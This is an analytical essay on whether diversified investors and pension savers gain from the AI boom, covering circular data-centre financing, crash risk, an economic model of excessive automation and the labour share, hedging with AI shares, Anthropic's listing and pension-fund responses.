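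Neither total is a forecast of losses. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the Fed's figure from seven companies' filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, while only about 4% was guarantees for other companies. The Fed's figure is also a maximum and does not discount payments due many years from now. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio, pays out only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay.

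Even so, guarantees like this are part of what people mean by circular financing. Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the designer's chips. The designer reports $10 billion of sales, which investors may take as evidence of demand. The developer then borrows to buy more chips, using the chips as security, and the designer guarantees the lender that they will keep a certain value. If the developer fails, the designer loses its investment and a customer, and has to pay the lender. The Fed describes such arrangements and concludes that the companies involved may be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets show. The ECB adds that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge.

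Losses could also reach investors who own few AI shares. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, and others involved in financing advanced computing, such as private lenders and utilities. The Bank of England warns that growing links in AI financing make trouble in one market more likely to spread to another, although it found that spillovers had been limited so far and that the British financial system had held up well.

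Britain's Pensions Regulator warned pension trustees about hidden exposure to AI in guidance that Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026) covered on 22 October. According to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on "hidden" AI risks in pension portfolios*, the regulator wants trustees to add up direct and indirect exposure across all their schemes' assets, test the portfolio under "severe but plausible" conditions, and check whether diversification would still work if assets began to fall together.

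If AI shares halved and nothing else changed, a portfolio with a fifth in AI would lose 10%, and one with a third would lose about 17%. If everything else also fell 15%, the losses would be 22% and 27%. The gap between the two portfolios is smaller in the second case, so a low AI weight gives less protection in a broader crash.

### Why the danger of a crash pushes both ways

A slowdown costs investors more in a fragile market, because rent and interest fall due whether or not a new model is earning money. If a company has $100 billion of data centres and other assets and $40 billion of debt, its shareholders' stake is worth $60 billion. A delay that takes 10% off the value of the assets leaves the debt unchanged, so the shares fall by a sixth, to $50 billion. With AI at a third of the portfolio, the other companies would then have to gain 8.3% to offset the loss, rather than the 5% needed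 if AI shares fell by only 10%. A large enough fall could also set off the crash, which would make d negative.

The same fragility is a reason to want less spending. If AI profits are going to disappoint, investors would do better to find out before the industry borrows another $680 billion. This matters especially to a universal owner, because it owns the lenders and suppliers as well as the borrowers.

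Some invented numbers show how closely the two effects can balance. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crash, which would cost the portfolio 20% if construction slowed now and 30% if it continued at full speed for two more years. Slowing down would cut the expected loss from 6% of the portfolio to 4%. But if announcing the slowdown raised the chance of a crash to 30%, the expected loss would return to 6% and the investor would gain nothing. How the slowdown happens therefore matters a great deal, because companies that expect a limit can sign fewer leases beforehand than companies that are stopped suddenly.

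Restraint may also save much less than the headline fall in share prices. If AI shares cost twice what their future profits justify, they will eventually lose half their price, however many data centres the companies build. Building fewer can save the money that would have gone into unneeded data centres, and prevent the damage to banks and other companies when the loans that paid for them go bad.

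### Spending less is different from being careful

An investor worried about debt wants AI companies to build fewer data centres, while one worried about dangerous systems wants them to test and control their models better. A company can do either without the other. It could cancel half its construction and still release its next model with no extra testing, or keep building at full speed but hold a finished model back for three months while outsiders examine it.

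Caldecott's framework keeps these concerns apart. "Transition risk" is the chance that AI-related investments lose value, and "societal risk" is the chance that AI does more harm to society than it can absorb. Combining them gives four scenarios:

| | AI investments hold their value | AI investments lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Society avoids serious harm | Goldilocks | Luddite |
| AI does serious harm | Gilded Cage | Icarus |

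An index investor with a third of the portfolio in AI has most reason to fear the "Luddite" scenario, a slowdown in which regulation, a public backlash and poor economics hold AI back. In the "Gilded Cage" scenario, AI spreads and leaves a two-tier economy, but the same investor's fund might do well. Caldecott also separates investors who mainly fear catastrophe and loss of control ("safety first") from those who mainly fear that investment has run far ahead of returns ("capital discipline"). The second group may welcome the cancellation of a data centre without having any view on how to test AI models.

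Spending cuts could make AI less safe. A company under pressure from its lenders may release products sooner to bring in revenue, or cut staff who do not produce any. Safety work may in turn make a crash less likely, because a serious accident could suddenly weaken public trust. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned in November that AI investment threatens financial stability if returns disappoint or if public trust weakens, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

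The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and that AI is making cyberattacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to the financial system. Many financial companies rely on the same technology and the same few providers, so one failure could hit many of them at once. In the inequality, better control of AI agents would make d positive even if AI companies built every data centre they had planned. This is a stronger financial argument for safety than the size of AI companies' debts, which mainly supports borrowing less.

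### What funds are doing about it

In a survey of 90 sovereign wealth funds by the asset manager Invesco, more than half named market concentration as the top risk of investing in AI. Some funds have begun to turn investments down. Monte Tarbox, chief investment officer of New York City's pension funds, recently declined to invest in a private equity fund because it held too much AI. Tarbox did not want to have to explain later why the city had said yes to everything. Equable estimates that 14.8% of the city's pension assets are already in AI-related companies.

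Others are trying to measure what they own before they change it. Marsh, an adviser formerly called Mercer, spent six months building a system that uses AI agents to trace where public and private companies get their revenue and profits. In June, Aware Super, an Australian fund with A$240 billion, finished a platform that can track AI exposure across the whole fund. Both efforts fit what the British regulator asks of trustees. The regulator's five expectations are about how well a scheme would survive a shock. None involves asking AI companies to behave differently, and together they do little to make a shock less likely.

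A fund can also cut its stake in the hyperscalers by holding fewer American shares than the index does. But three chip makers make up more than a quarter of the main emerging-markets index, so a fund that moves that money into Asian shares may just be replacing companies that buy AI chips with companies that make them.

Avoiding AI shares has been expensive. Over roughly the past two years, a Bloomberg index of AI-related shares beat the market by 11 percentage points a year. A fund that moved a tenth of its money from those shares into the wider market would have earned about 1.1 points less each year. Kari Vatanen of Elo, a Finnish pension insurer with €36 billion, acknowledges that limiting AI investments to stay diversified could hurt performance if AI keeps driving returns for several more years.

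This may be why most funds have not moved far despite the concern. Markov Processes International, a research firm, analysed about 50 large pension funds and found that their average excess exposure to AI was close to zero. CalPERS was an exception, as its excess exposure had been rising, mainly because of its investments in large private companies.

A fund that cuts its AI holdings also gains a stronger financial reason to want caution from AI companies. If a precaution lowers those companies' value by 10%, a fund with a fifth of its portfolio in AI breaks even when its other holdings gain 2.5% as a result. With a tenth in AI, it needs a gain of only 1.1%. However, halving its holdings halves the votes it can use to press for caution.

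## Do shareholders gain when AI replaces workers?

Most companies in a diversified portfolio buy AI rather than sell it, and many hope it will do work for less than they pay employees. Suppose a company has sales of $100, wages of $50, other costs of $40 and a profit of $10. If AI takes over a tenth of the employees' work and does it for $1.50 instead of $5, profit rises by $3.50, or 35%. If investors expect the saving to last and still pay the same multiple of profit, the share price also rises by 35%.

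A modest saving on labour can matter this much because profit is usually small compared with the wage bill. But the calculation assumes that competitors do not force the company to cut prices, and that its customers have as much to spend as before. The second assumption becomes doubtful when many companies replace workers at once, because workers are also customers.

### Income that moved from workers to shareholders

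The labour share is the part of national or company income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. There is good evidence that shareholders gain when it falls, though it predates the current AI boom. Between 1989 and 2017, the total value of American shares per person grew by 7.2% a year after inflation. In *How the Wealth Was Won*, Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025) estimated how much of this rise came from economic growth and how much from changes in who receives the income, the price investors put on risk, and interest rates.

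Income that moved to shareholders, mainly from workers, accounts for 40% of the rise in the stock market's value. Economic growth accounts for only 25%, a lower price of risk for 21% and lower interest rates for 14%. The market grew 7.2% a year, which multiplied its value about sevenfold over the period, and the shift in income contributed roughly 2.9 of those 7.2 percentage points.

The exact split depends on the model, since nobody can observe the price of risk directly. But the effect is large, and it came while the economy was slowing. Shareholders can therefore do well for decades by receiving a larger share of slow-growing output, which is one reason to doubt that what benefits their portfolios also benefits the economy.

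### How much of the recent fall is due to AI?

The labour share has since fallen further. American workers received 52.8% of business income in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that the series began in 1947 and that the share was 63.9% in early 2000. The share that does not go to workers has therefore grown from 36.1% to 47.2%, an increase of almost a third. Shareholders do not get all of it, because it also covers interest, rent and the replacement of worn-out equipment.

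The same pattern appears in a broader measure, workers' share of gross domestic income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of that income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. This means only that other income is growing faster than pay, not that pay is falling. Crosby reports from official data that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first.

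AI is not responsible for most of the fall in US workers' share of national income. The Fed governor Michael Barr said in November that this share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts it at mostly 54% to 57% since 2010. Before this year's record lows, workers had therefore already lost roughly 7 to 10 of the 11 points they have lost since 2000. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks that the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

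The AI boom could also lower the labour share without AI replacing any workers. A chip designer with huge profits and few employees lowers the average as it grows.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) collects cases in which AI seems to have replaced people. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, with AI cited as a main reason in over half of the cases. The paper also cites early research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggesting that entry-level workers are suffering most.

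An employer's explanation is weak evidence, though, because "AI made these jobs unnecessary" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". The wider labour market also looks healthy. Unemployment was still fairly low in September, as Crosby acknowledges, and in early December International Business Times reported that new claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in decades. Those claims can miss a graduate who never gets a first job, but mass layoffs across the economy would probably show up in them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement on the scale they fear has not happened yet. For now, most of the saving on wages is still only an expectation among shareholders.

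### Why competing companies may automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* examines what happens if replacing workers does save companies money across the economy. A company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages but loses only a little of the worker's spending, because the worker bought most things from other companies. Each company therefore ignores most of the damage it does to demand. This is the kind of externality that universal owners are supposed to care about.

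The model has N identical companies in one industry, and each chooses what fraction of its tasks to give to AI. The choice depends on these quantities:

- w is the wage for a task (not the portfolio weight that the letter stood for earlier);
- s is the saving per automated task, or the wage minus the cost of AI;
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products;
- η is the share of a displaced worker's lost pay that a new job or benefits replace;
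- k is the adjustment cost. Companies automate the easiest tasks first, so a company that has automated half of its tasks pays half of k to convert the next one.

Each automated task reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, which is the worker's lost income times the share of it the worker would have spent in the industry. The N companies split the industry's revenue equally, so the one that automates loses only ℓ/N.

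A company keeps automating until the saving on the next task no longer covers the cost of converting it plus the company's own share of the lost sales. An owner of every company would count all of the lost sales. The fractions they automate are:

competition: (s − ℓ/N)/k

joint-profit pace: (s − ℓ)/k

The joint-profit pace is the speed of AI adoption that would maximise all companies' combined profits. Both fractions lie between zero and one. The difference between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of competitors and is zero if there is only one company.

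Companies will automate at the competitive pace even if every chief executive can foresee the result, because this is another prisoner's dilemma like the one Alexander describes.

### What the difference is worth

In an example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half of their income in the industry, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost pay. If the wage is $100, replacing a worker with AI saves $70, which is s. The displaced worker loses $70 of income after new pay or benefits, and would have spent half of that in the industry, so ℓ is $35. Let k equal the wage.

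A very large number of competing companies would then automate 70% of tasks, while someone who owned them all would choose to automate 35%. Seven competing companies would automate 65%.

Once a company has automated 70% of its tasks, automating the next one costs $70, exactly what it saves. The last task it automates therefore adds nothing to its own profit, but reduces the industry's sales by $35. A diversified owner would want companies to automate slightly less, because this would preserve industry sales at almost no cost to the companies that cut back.

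In the model, companies that automate 70% of tasks save $4,900 in wages for every 100 tasks, but they lose $2,450 in sales and spend $2,450 on conversion, so their profit does not rise. If they all automated 35%, they would save $2,450, lose $1,225 in sales and spend about $610 on conversion, and profit would rise by about $610. Competition eliminates this entire gain by pushing companies to automate 70%.

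Competition uses up exactly all of the shareholders' gain here because ℓ happens to be half of s. If ℓ were larger, competition would leave shareholders worse off than if AI had never arrived, and if it were smaller, they would keep part of the gain.

| Who sets the pace | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per 100 tasks | Workers' income compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing companies | 70% | $0 | 51% |
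| An owner of every company | 35% | +$610 | 76% |
| A planner who gives workers a weight of 0.2 | 17.5% | +$460 | 88% |

The planner in the last row values workers' income as well as profit. With a weight μ of 0.2 on workers and 0.8 on owners, a dollar of wages counts a quarter as much as a dollar of profit. This subtracts μℓ/(λ(1 − μ)k) from the joint-profit pace, halving it from 35% to 17.5%. If μ were one third or more, the planner would automate nothing.

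The planner's figures are probably too low because they count profit and workers' income but not what customers gain when companies in the model sell the same output as before at lower prices. This omission doesn't matter to an investor interested only in profits. The table shows that a diversified shareholder's interests only partly match those of workers. Both would prefer 35% to 70%, but below 35% every further reduction that helps workers costs shareholders money.

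### If investors can influence only half the companies

No investor can set the pace for a whole industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that a coalition of M companies maximising its members' combined profit would automate a fraction (s − Mℓ/N)/k of their tasks. If half of the companies join, members automate 52.5% of their tasks and the rest stay at 70%. Profit per 100 tasks rises by about $150 for members and $310 for non-members.

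The model's coalition is an agreement among companies, but the same formula describes an investor who owns half of the industry and can coordinate that half. An index investor differs because it also owns part of the companies it cannot influence. To extend the model, suppose an index investor owns the whole industry but can influence only half. It would want that half to slow down all the way to 35%, because lost sales at any company reduce its portfolio's profit. Portfolio profit would rise by half as much as it would if every company slowed down.

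All of that gain goes to the companies that carry on at 70%, which make about $610 more per 100 tasks. The companies that slow down to 35% make no more than they did under full competition, and any one of them could add $610 by moving to 70% instead. A director who owes a duty to one of these companies would find the investor's request to slow down hard to accept. If the companies that carry on are privately owned, the index investor gets none of their gain, so 52.5% is the better choice after all.

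Restraint has one advantage here over the climate case, where other producers can make up for whatever listed oil companies cut. In this model, rivals do not automate more when one company automates less. That result depends on AI only cutting costs. In a version where AI also lets each worker's replacement produce more, a company can take customers from slower rivals, so companies are again under pressure to keep up. Because they all expand together, none gains market share, and the gap widens between how fast they automate under competition and the pace that would maximize their joint profit.

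### When shareholders would want no automation, or more of it

An owner of every company would want no automation if the sales lost per automated task (ℓ) were at least as large as the savings (s). For example, if AI costs half the wage and workers spend 80% of their income in the industry, with everything else as before, each automated task saves $50 but reduces sales by $56. Competing companies would still automate half of their tasks, and their profit would fall by $1,550 per 100 tasks.

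Cheaper AI makes this case less likely. If AI cost nothing, replacing a worker would save the whole wage, and workers cannot normally spend more than their wage in one industry. In the original example, free AI would raise the joint-profit pace from 35% to 65% and the competitive pace from 70% to 100%. Shareholders would still prefer some restraint, but they would want most work automated.

The adjustment cost, k, matters just as much, and nobody has a good measure of it. If k were $35 instead of $100, the joint-profit pace would be 100%, the same as under competition, and shareholders would gain nothing from slower adoption. Profit would rise by $1,750 per 100 tasks. AI agents that fit easily into a company's existing systems would lower k, so progress in AI may weaken the financial case for slowing adoption even as more people lose their jobs.

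The answer reverses if displaced workers end up better paid. If their new jobs pay 120% of what they earned before, each automated task adds $10 to the industry's sales. Competing companies would still automate 70% of tasks, but someone who owned them all would want 80%, because each company ignores the extra customers it creates for the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas name building data centres and power plants as one possible source of such jobs. But they think displaced workers in most economies would earn less than before, since earlier waves of displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

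Shareholders gain from better re-employment well before that point. If new jobs and benefits replaced 60% of lost pay instead of 30%, competing companies would make $1,050 more per 100 tasks than without AI, even though they still automated 70% of tasks. That is more than the $610 they would gain from perfect coordination if only 30% of lost pay were replaced. A diversified investor may therefore have a stronger interest in how quickly people find comparable work than in how many tasks companies automate.

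This also affects the value of a delay. The model covers a single period, so it cannot be used to distinguish automating less from automating later. Six months of extra testing would probably not change how many claims clerks an insurer eventually needs. But it could help shareholders if it gave more of the clerks time to retrain or find another job before thousands of others started looking.

### How far to trust the model

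Of the assumptions a fund might base its policy on, I would least like to guess how much of a worker's spending goes back to companies in the portfolio.

 

The joint-profit pace in the example is 56% when λ is 0.2 and 7% when λ is 0.9. An owner of the whole stock market receives more of what workers spend than a single industry does, which favours the higher λ. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly argue that a one-industry model understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. However, even an owner of every listed company receives nothing from what workers pay a private landlord or spend at an unlisted restaurant.

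The model includes a fixed amount of demand from outside the industry, which raises profits but doesn't change either pace. In practice, an American software company that sells to customers in Germany loses few sales when it lays off staff in Ohio. A fund that owns only American shares should use a lower λ than one that owns shares worldwide, because some of the spending that American workers cut would have gone to foreign companies.

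The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Most of the problem remains even when owners' spending can help make up for lost customers. If owners spend half of their profits in the industry, seven competing companies automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, and a very large number of companies still automate 70%. The last task that a company automates costs as much to convert as it saves, so it gives the owners no extra profit to spend, while the displaced worker still spends less.

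The basic model also holds wages fixed. If displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall by 20%, AI saves only $50 per task and ℓ falls to $28. The formulas then give 50% for competition and 22% for the joint-profit pace, so the gap narrows but remains. But the joint-profit formula leaves out automation's effect on wages, which an owner of every employer might take into account. For each dollar cut from the remaining workers' pay, the companies save a dollar and lose about 50 cents of sales. A purely self-interested owner of the whole market could therefore want more automation than the formula suggests, because automation holds down everyone's pay.

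The model also ignores who receives the $30 that a company pays for each automated task. This matters especially to index investors, because they own the companies that sell the AI. If $15 of the $30 is profit for a listed AI company, the portfolio gains $85 from each task instead of $70, and the best pace for the portfolio rises from 35% to 50%. Competition still pushes companies to automate faster than that, but the gap is more than 40% smaller.

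Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that one sign of the trap would be profits falling while companies laid off large numbers of people. American data for 2026 show neither falling profits nor mass layoffs. Record profits do not refute the model, since it predicts that profits will fall only once displacement is widespread, but they suggest that displacement has not yet reached the point where it hurts shareholders.

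### Who would get the money from a tax on automation?

Most of the remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider do not change how fast competing companies automate. A universal basic income gives households more to spend, and a profit tax takes a fixed share of a company's earnings, but neither changes whether the next task is worth automating. Giving workers a share of profits reduces excess automation but does not eliminate it. A voluntary agreement among companies would be hard to enforce, because each company gains by breaking it and cannot easily see how much its rivals have automated.

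The remedy that works in the model is a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, which makes a company pay for the sales that other companies lose when it automates. With many companies, the tax in the example is $35 per task, and it cuts the share of tasks they automate from 70% to 35%.

Shareholders might still oppose the tax. At 35% automation, it raises $1,225 for every 100 tasks, twice the $610 that companies gain from the slower pace. If the government keeps the money, profit is about $610 lower than under unrestrained competition. Shareholders break even if half of the money returns to the companies. Equal payments to all workers would achieve this, since workers spend half of their income in the industry. So even a universal owner that agrees companies are automating too fast has a financial reason to support the tax only if it expects companies to recover more than half of the revenue.

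### From lost pay to the rest of the portfolio

Layoffs could hurt diversified investors in ways other than lost sales, according to a blog post for the Principles for Responsible Investment by Thomas Abrams, who heads its work on human rights and social issues. Laid-off homeowners could default on their mortgages, which would lower property values and hurt securities backed by home loans. Governments could collect less tax just as they have to spend more on benefits, which would make their bonds riskier. Private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) could also suffer. These losses could make one another worse, and Abrams thinks share prices reflect little of this so far.

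The first steps of this argument have the strongest evidence. Past layoffs caused lasting losses of earnings, and AI can now do the work of many people who spend a lot. The top 20% of American earners account for 59% of consumer spending, according to an analysis of Federal Reserve data that Abrams cites. Losing well-paid office jobs could therefore hurt sales more than losing the same number of factory jobs did.

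How much more is uncertain. Abrams quotes an estimate that a 2% fall in white-collar employment could reduce discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. That is plausible, since households cut back on holidays before essentials such as heating, but it is a single estimate of something that has not yet happened. If it is right, some companies would be severely affected. For example, a hotel chain with sales of $100 and costs of $90, half of them fixed, would see its profit fall from $10 to $7.80 if sales fell by 4%. If the chain also replaced 2% of a $50 wage bill with AI at 30% of the cost, it would save 70 cents, about a third of the lost profit. A maker of industrial pumps might get the same saving and lose hardly any customers.

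The bank UBS estimates that 25% to 35% of the private credit market is exposed to disruption from AI, and that default rates could reach 13% in a severe scenario. But much of that exposure may have little to do with unemployment. A software company that loses its customers to an AI product can default on its loans even if every household keeps its income. Counting such defaults as a result of job losses would exaggerate the case for slowing automation, although they may still be a reason to worry about how quickly AI disrupts other businesses.

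The mortgage and tax links rest on reasoning alone, though both are sensible. A large enough rise in unemployment would surely cause some mortgage defaults and some loss of tax revenue. But Abrams doesn't estimate how many jobs AI would have to replace before banks or government bonds were in trouble, which would depend on how much the government supported incomes. More generous benefits would protect mortgages and retailers while adding to public debt, so an investor who owns shares, property and government bonds would see part of the loss shift to the bonds.

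## Do the savers behind the portfolio gain as well?

A pension scheme member who is still working has two assets, her portfolio and her future wages, and the wages are often worth more. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $50,000 a year for 15 years is worth about $600,000 today. Suppose she has $200,000 in an index fund. If AI lowers her future wages by 10%, she loses $60,000, and the fund has to gain 30% to make up for it.

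To make up for lower wages, a saver needs a percentage gain on her savings equal to her percentage wage loss times the ratio of her future wages to her savings. That ratio usually falls with age, as in these invented examples, where every saver earns $50,000 a year until retirement.

| Saver | Future wages | Index fund | Fund gain that offsets a 10% wage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years from retirement | $1,200,000 | $10,000 | 1,200% |
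| 15 years from retirement | $600,000 | $200,000 | 30% |
| 5 years from retirement | $230,000 | $400,000 | 6% |
| Retired | $0 | $400,000 | 0% |

A retiree keeps any gain in full, although her state pension may fall if it depends on taxes on other people's wages. The youngest worker will buy most of her shares later, so if AI has pushed prices up by then, most of the gain will have gone to people who already owned shares.

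A fund gain that offsets the average wage loss can still leave some members worse off. A rise in the index fund gives every member the same percentage gain, but AI will not cut everyone's pay by the same 10%. If the member with $200,000 loses half of her future wages and her colleagues lose nothing, the fund has to gain 150% to make up her loss.

### Who owns the shares?

If AI only moved income from wages to profits, shareholders as a group would gain what workers lost. But the poorer half of American households owned just 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). If $100 billion moved from wages to profits, and all of it went to American households in proportion to their holdings, the poorer half would get about $1.1 billion.

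At the other end, the wealthiest 1% held $28.3 trillion of these assets in the third quarter of 2025 and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*. The average household in the top 1% therefore owned about 12 times as much as the average household in the next 9%. These figures somewhat overstate the concentration of index-fund wealth because they also count stakes in privately held corporations as shares.

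Workplace pensions spread the gains more widely. In defined contribution pensions, a member's pension depends on what her own pot earns, and the top 1% hold only about 12% of the money, according to two Federal Reserve series. They held 31.7% of all household wealth in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). That wealth as a whole therefore depends heavily on the stock market, though the typical American depends on the market much less.

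### AI shares as insurance against AI

A worker who worries about her wages could hold a larger proportion of AI shares than the index does, since those shares should do well in a future where her job does badly. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, works out how such hedging would affect share prices in *Hedging the Singularity*.

In the model, AI capabilities have a small chance each year of jumping suddenly. A jump multiplies the economy's total consumption by 1 + η. It also cuts ordinary households' share of that consumption to a fraction φ of what it was, and the rest goes to the owners of private AI capital. Household consumption is therefore multiplied by φ(1 + η), and households lose if this is below 1.

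Chen's main example sets φ at 0.5 and 1 + η at 1.5. Suppose households start with $70 of every $100 of consumption and AI owners with $30. After the jump, total consumption rises to $150, but the households' share has halved from 70% to 35%, so they get $52.50, which is 25% less than before.

Shares in listed AI companies do well in that event. Total dividends rise by half, and the portion paid by these companies rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends more than triple. Other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. The money also arrives when households need it most. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to a household after a 25% fall in consumption as before.

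Investors will pay extra for an asset like that. If the annual chance of a jump is 0.5%, AI shares in the model cost 15.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 11 times theirs. At 1%, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3. The gap narrows if the jump might also cause human extinction, because no share pays anything after extinction.

Suppose the worker with $600,000 of future wages has 15% of her $200,000 index fund in AI shares, and share prices rise in line with dividends. The jump then lifts the fund by half, to $300,000. If she also lost half of her future wages, her total wealth would fall by 25%, as the average household's consumption does in the model. She could avoid this loss by keeping 65% of the fund in AI shares. But if the jump never came and AI shares crashed, she would have given up much of her diversification for nothing.

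Workers cannot all do this at once, because somebody has to own the rest of the market. When everyone tries to buy the same insurance, its price rises.

Much of the wealth that AI creates would also go to assets that savers can't buy, including founders' stakes, shares in unlisted companies, and companies that don't exist yet. For Chen, this is why the insurance is incomplete. If households could trade claims on all of this wealth, they could keep their 70% of the larger economy and consume $105 instead of $52.50.

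It is hard to tell whether investors buy AI shares for this reason. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has gained roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model, but could also be because investors simply expect AI companies to make a lot of money. In any case, index investors do not choose their AI holdings to match the risk to their jobs.

### Why a household might block AI that enriches the economy

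Chen then lets the jump turn out well or badly for households. There is a 70% chance that household consumption rises from $70 to $150 and a 30% chance that it falls to $52.50. Households can block AI development, but doing so permanently lowers their consumption by 1%.

The economy grows by half in both outcomes, so the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Households accept the gamble if they can trade claims on all AI capital. If they can't, they block it even though the good outcome is more than twice as likely, because the possible loss matters more to them than the possible gain. Chen suggests that some calls to slow AI may reflect this uninsurable risk, not just fear of technology.

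The argument is sound, but the example works only if households are very cautious. Chen sets risk aversion at 10 here, but at 4 when calculating share prices. At 10, a dollar is worth about 18 times as much after consumption falls by 25%. At 4, the same households would accept the gamble. So the model provides a coherent reason for some savers to oppose AI that raises total output, but it doesn't establish that most of them would.

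The government could provide the missing insurance. In Chen's main example, a tax of about 20% on AI owners' consumption would return households to where they started, even if a tenth of the revenue were wasted. A bigger jump in output would make this easier. If the economy grew tenfold and households' consumption would otherwise halve, a 30% tax would raise it to 3.5 times its starting level, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. However, the prospect of such a tax would reassure a household deciding today whether to oppose AI only if it believed that a future government would collect the tax and pay out the money.

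Chen wrote the paper's preface and most of an appendix, and says that AI agents generated the rest from a short specification. Chen chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. The agents assigned to find mistakes missed an error in Proposition 3, the formal version of the blocking result. Chen warns in the preface that the proposition is wrong as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out.

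One problem is that the paper gives extinction a score of zero and every level of consumption a negative score, which makes extinction look like an improvement. With extinction left out, households with a risk aversion of 10 in the example above still block AI. But the model then covers only the risk of becoming poorer, and the value people place on their lives needs separate treatment.

### How much do stock market listings help?

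When an AI developer goes public, savers can buy shares that only insiders and large investors could buy before. SpaceX, which includes xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic then broke that record when investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Up to 20% of the offered shares were for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

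The public still owns only a small part of Anthropic. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), which would mean the offering covered about 6% of it. Using the share count implied by MarketWatch's figures for 3 December, the offering covered about 9%.

Index investors own more of Anthropic through other companies' shares than they do directly. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At early December prices, the household with $125,000 in Vanguard's fund has roughly $700 of Anthropic through its Amazon and Alphabet shares. Its direct stake would be about $220 if the fund's index counted only the shares sold in the offering.

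Savers also invested late, after private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Most of the rise from nothing to $1.58 trillion therefore went to founders, employees and early backers. By 3 December, those who got shares at the $83 offer price had gained 46%, while those who bought at the first trade, at $111.50, had gained about 9%.

Some index funds will hold very little Anthropic stock for now. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 have more than $800 billion and may buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026). That is around $75 for every $10,000 in such a fund. Savers in S&P 500 funds may have to wait longer than twelve months, because the index also requires a profit over the past year (Veiga, *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic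 lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though much of this was a one-off charge (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Stan also reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

These listings narrow the gap in Chen's model, since people can now insure themselves with shares in at least some leading developers. They still can't buy shares in companies that nobody has founded yet. The listings also don't help people who have little to invest. If a worker puts her entire $5,000 of savings into AI shares and they rise by 220%, as AI dividends do in Chen's example, she gains $11,000, which covers less than a fifth of a $60,000 wage loss.

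The shares give savers little control either. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Unlike Chen's households, Anthropic's public shareholders therefore can't block AI development.

### Can a pension fund count its members' jobs?

Suppose a cautious AI measure would reduce the worker's $200,000 pension fund by 2%, or $4,000, but protect 1% of her future wages, or $6,000. She would be $2,000 better off, but the fund's managers would oppose the measure if they considered only returns.

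The conflict is sharper when the fund pays for the technology that replaces its own members. In a column for Institutional Investor, Angelo Calvello argues that union pension funds should stop committing new money to private funds that back companies whose AI replaces workers. One of these companies, Artisan, advertises with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". When Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, put his case to the chief investment officer of a union fund, the officer replied, "We're slitting our workers' throats with their own capital."

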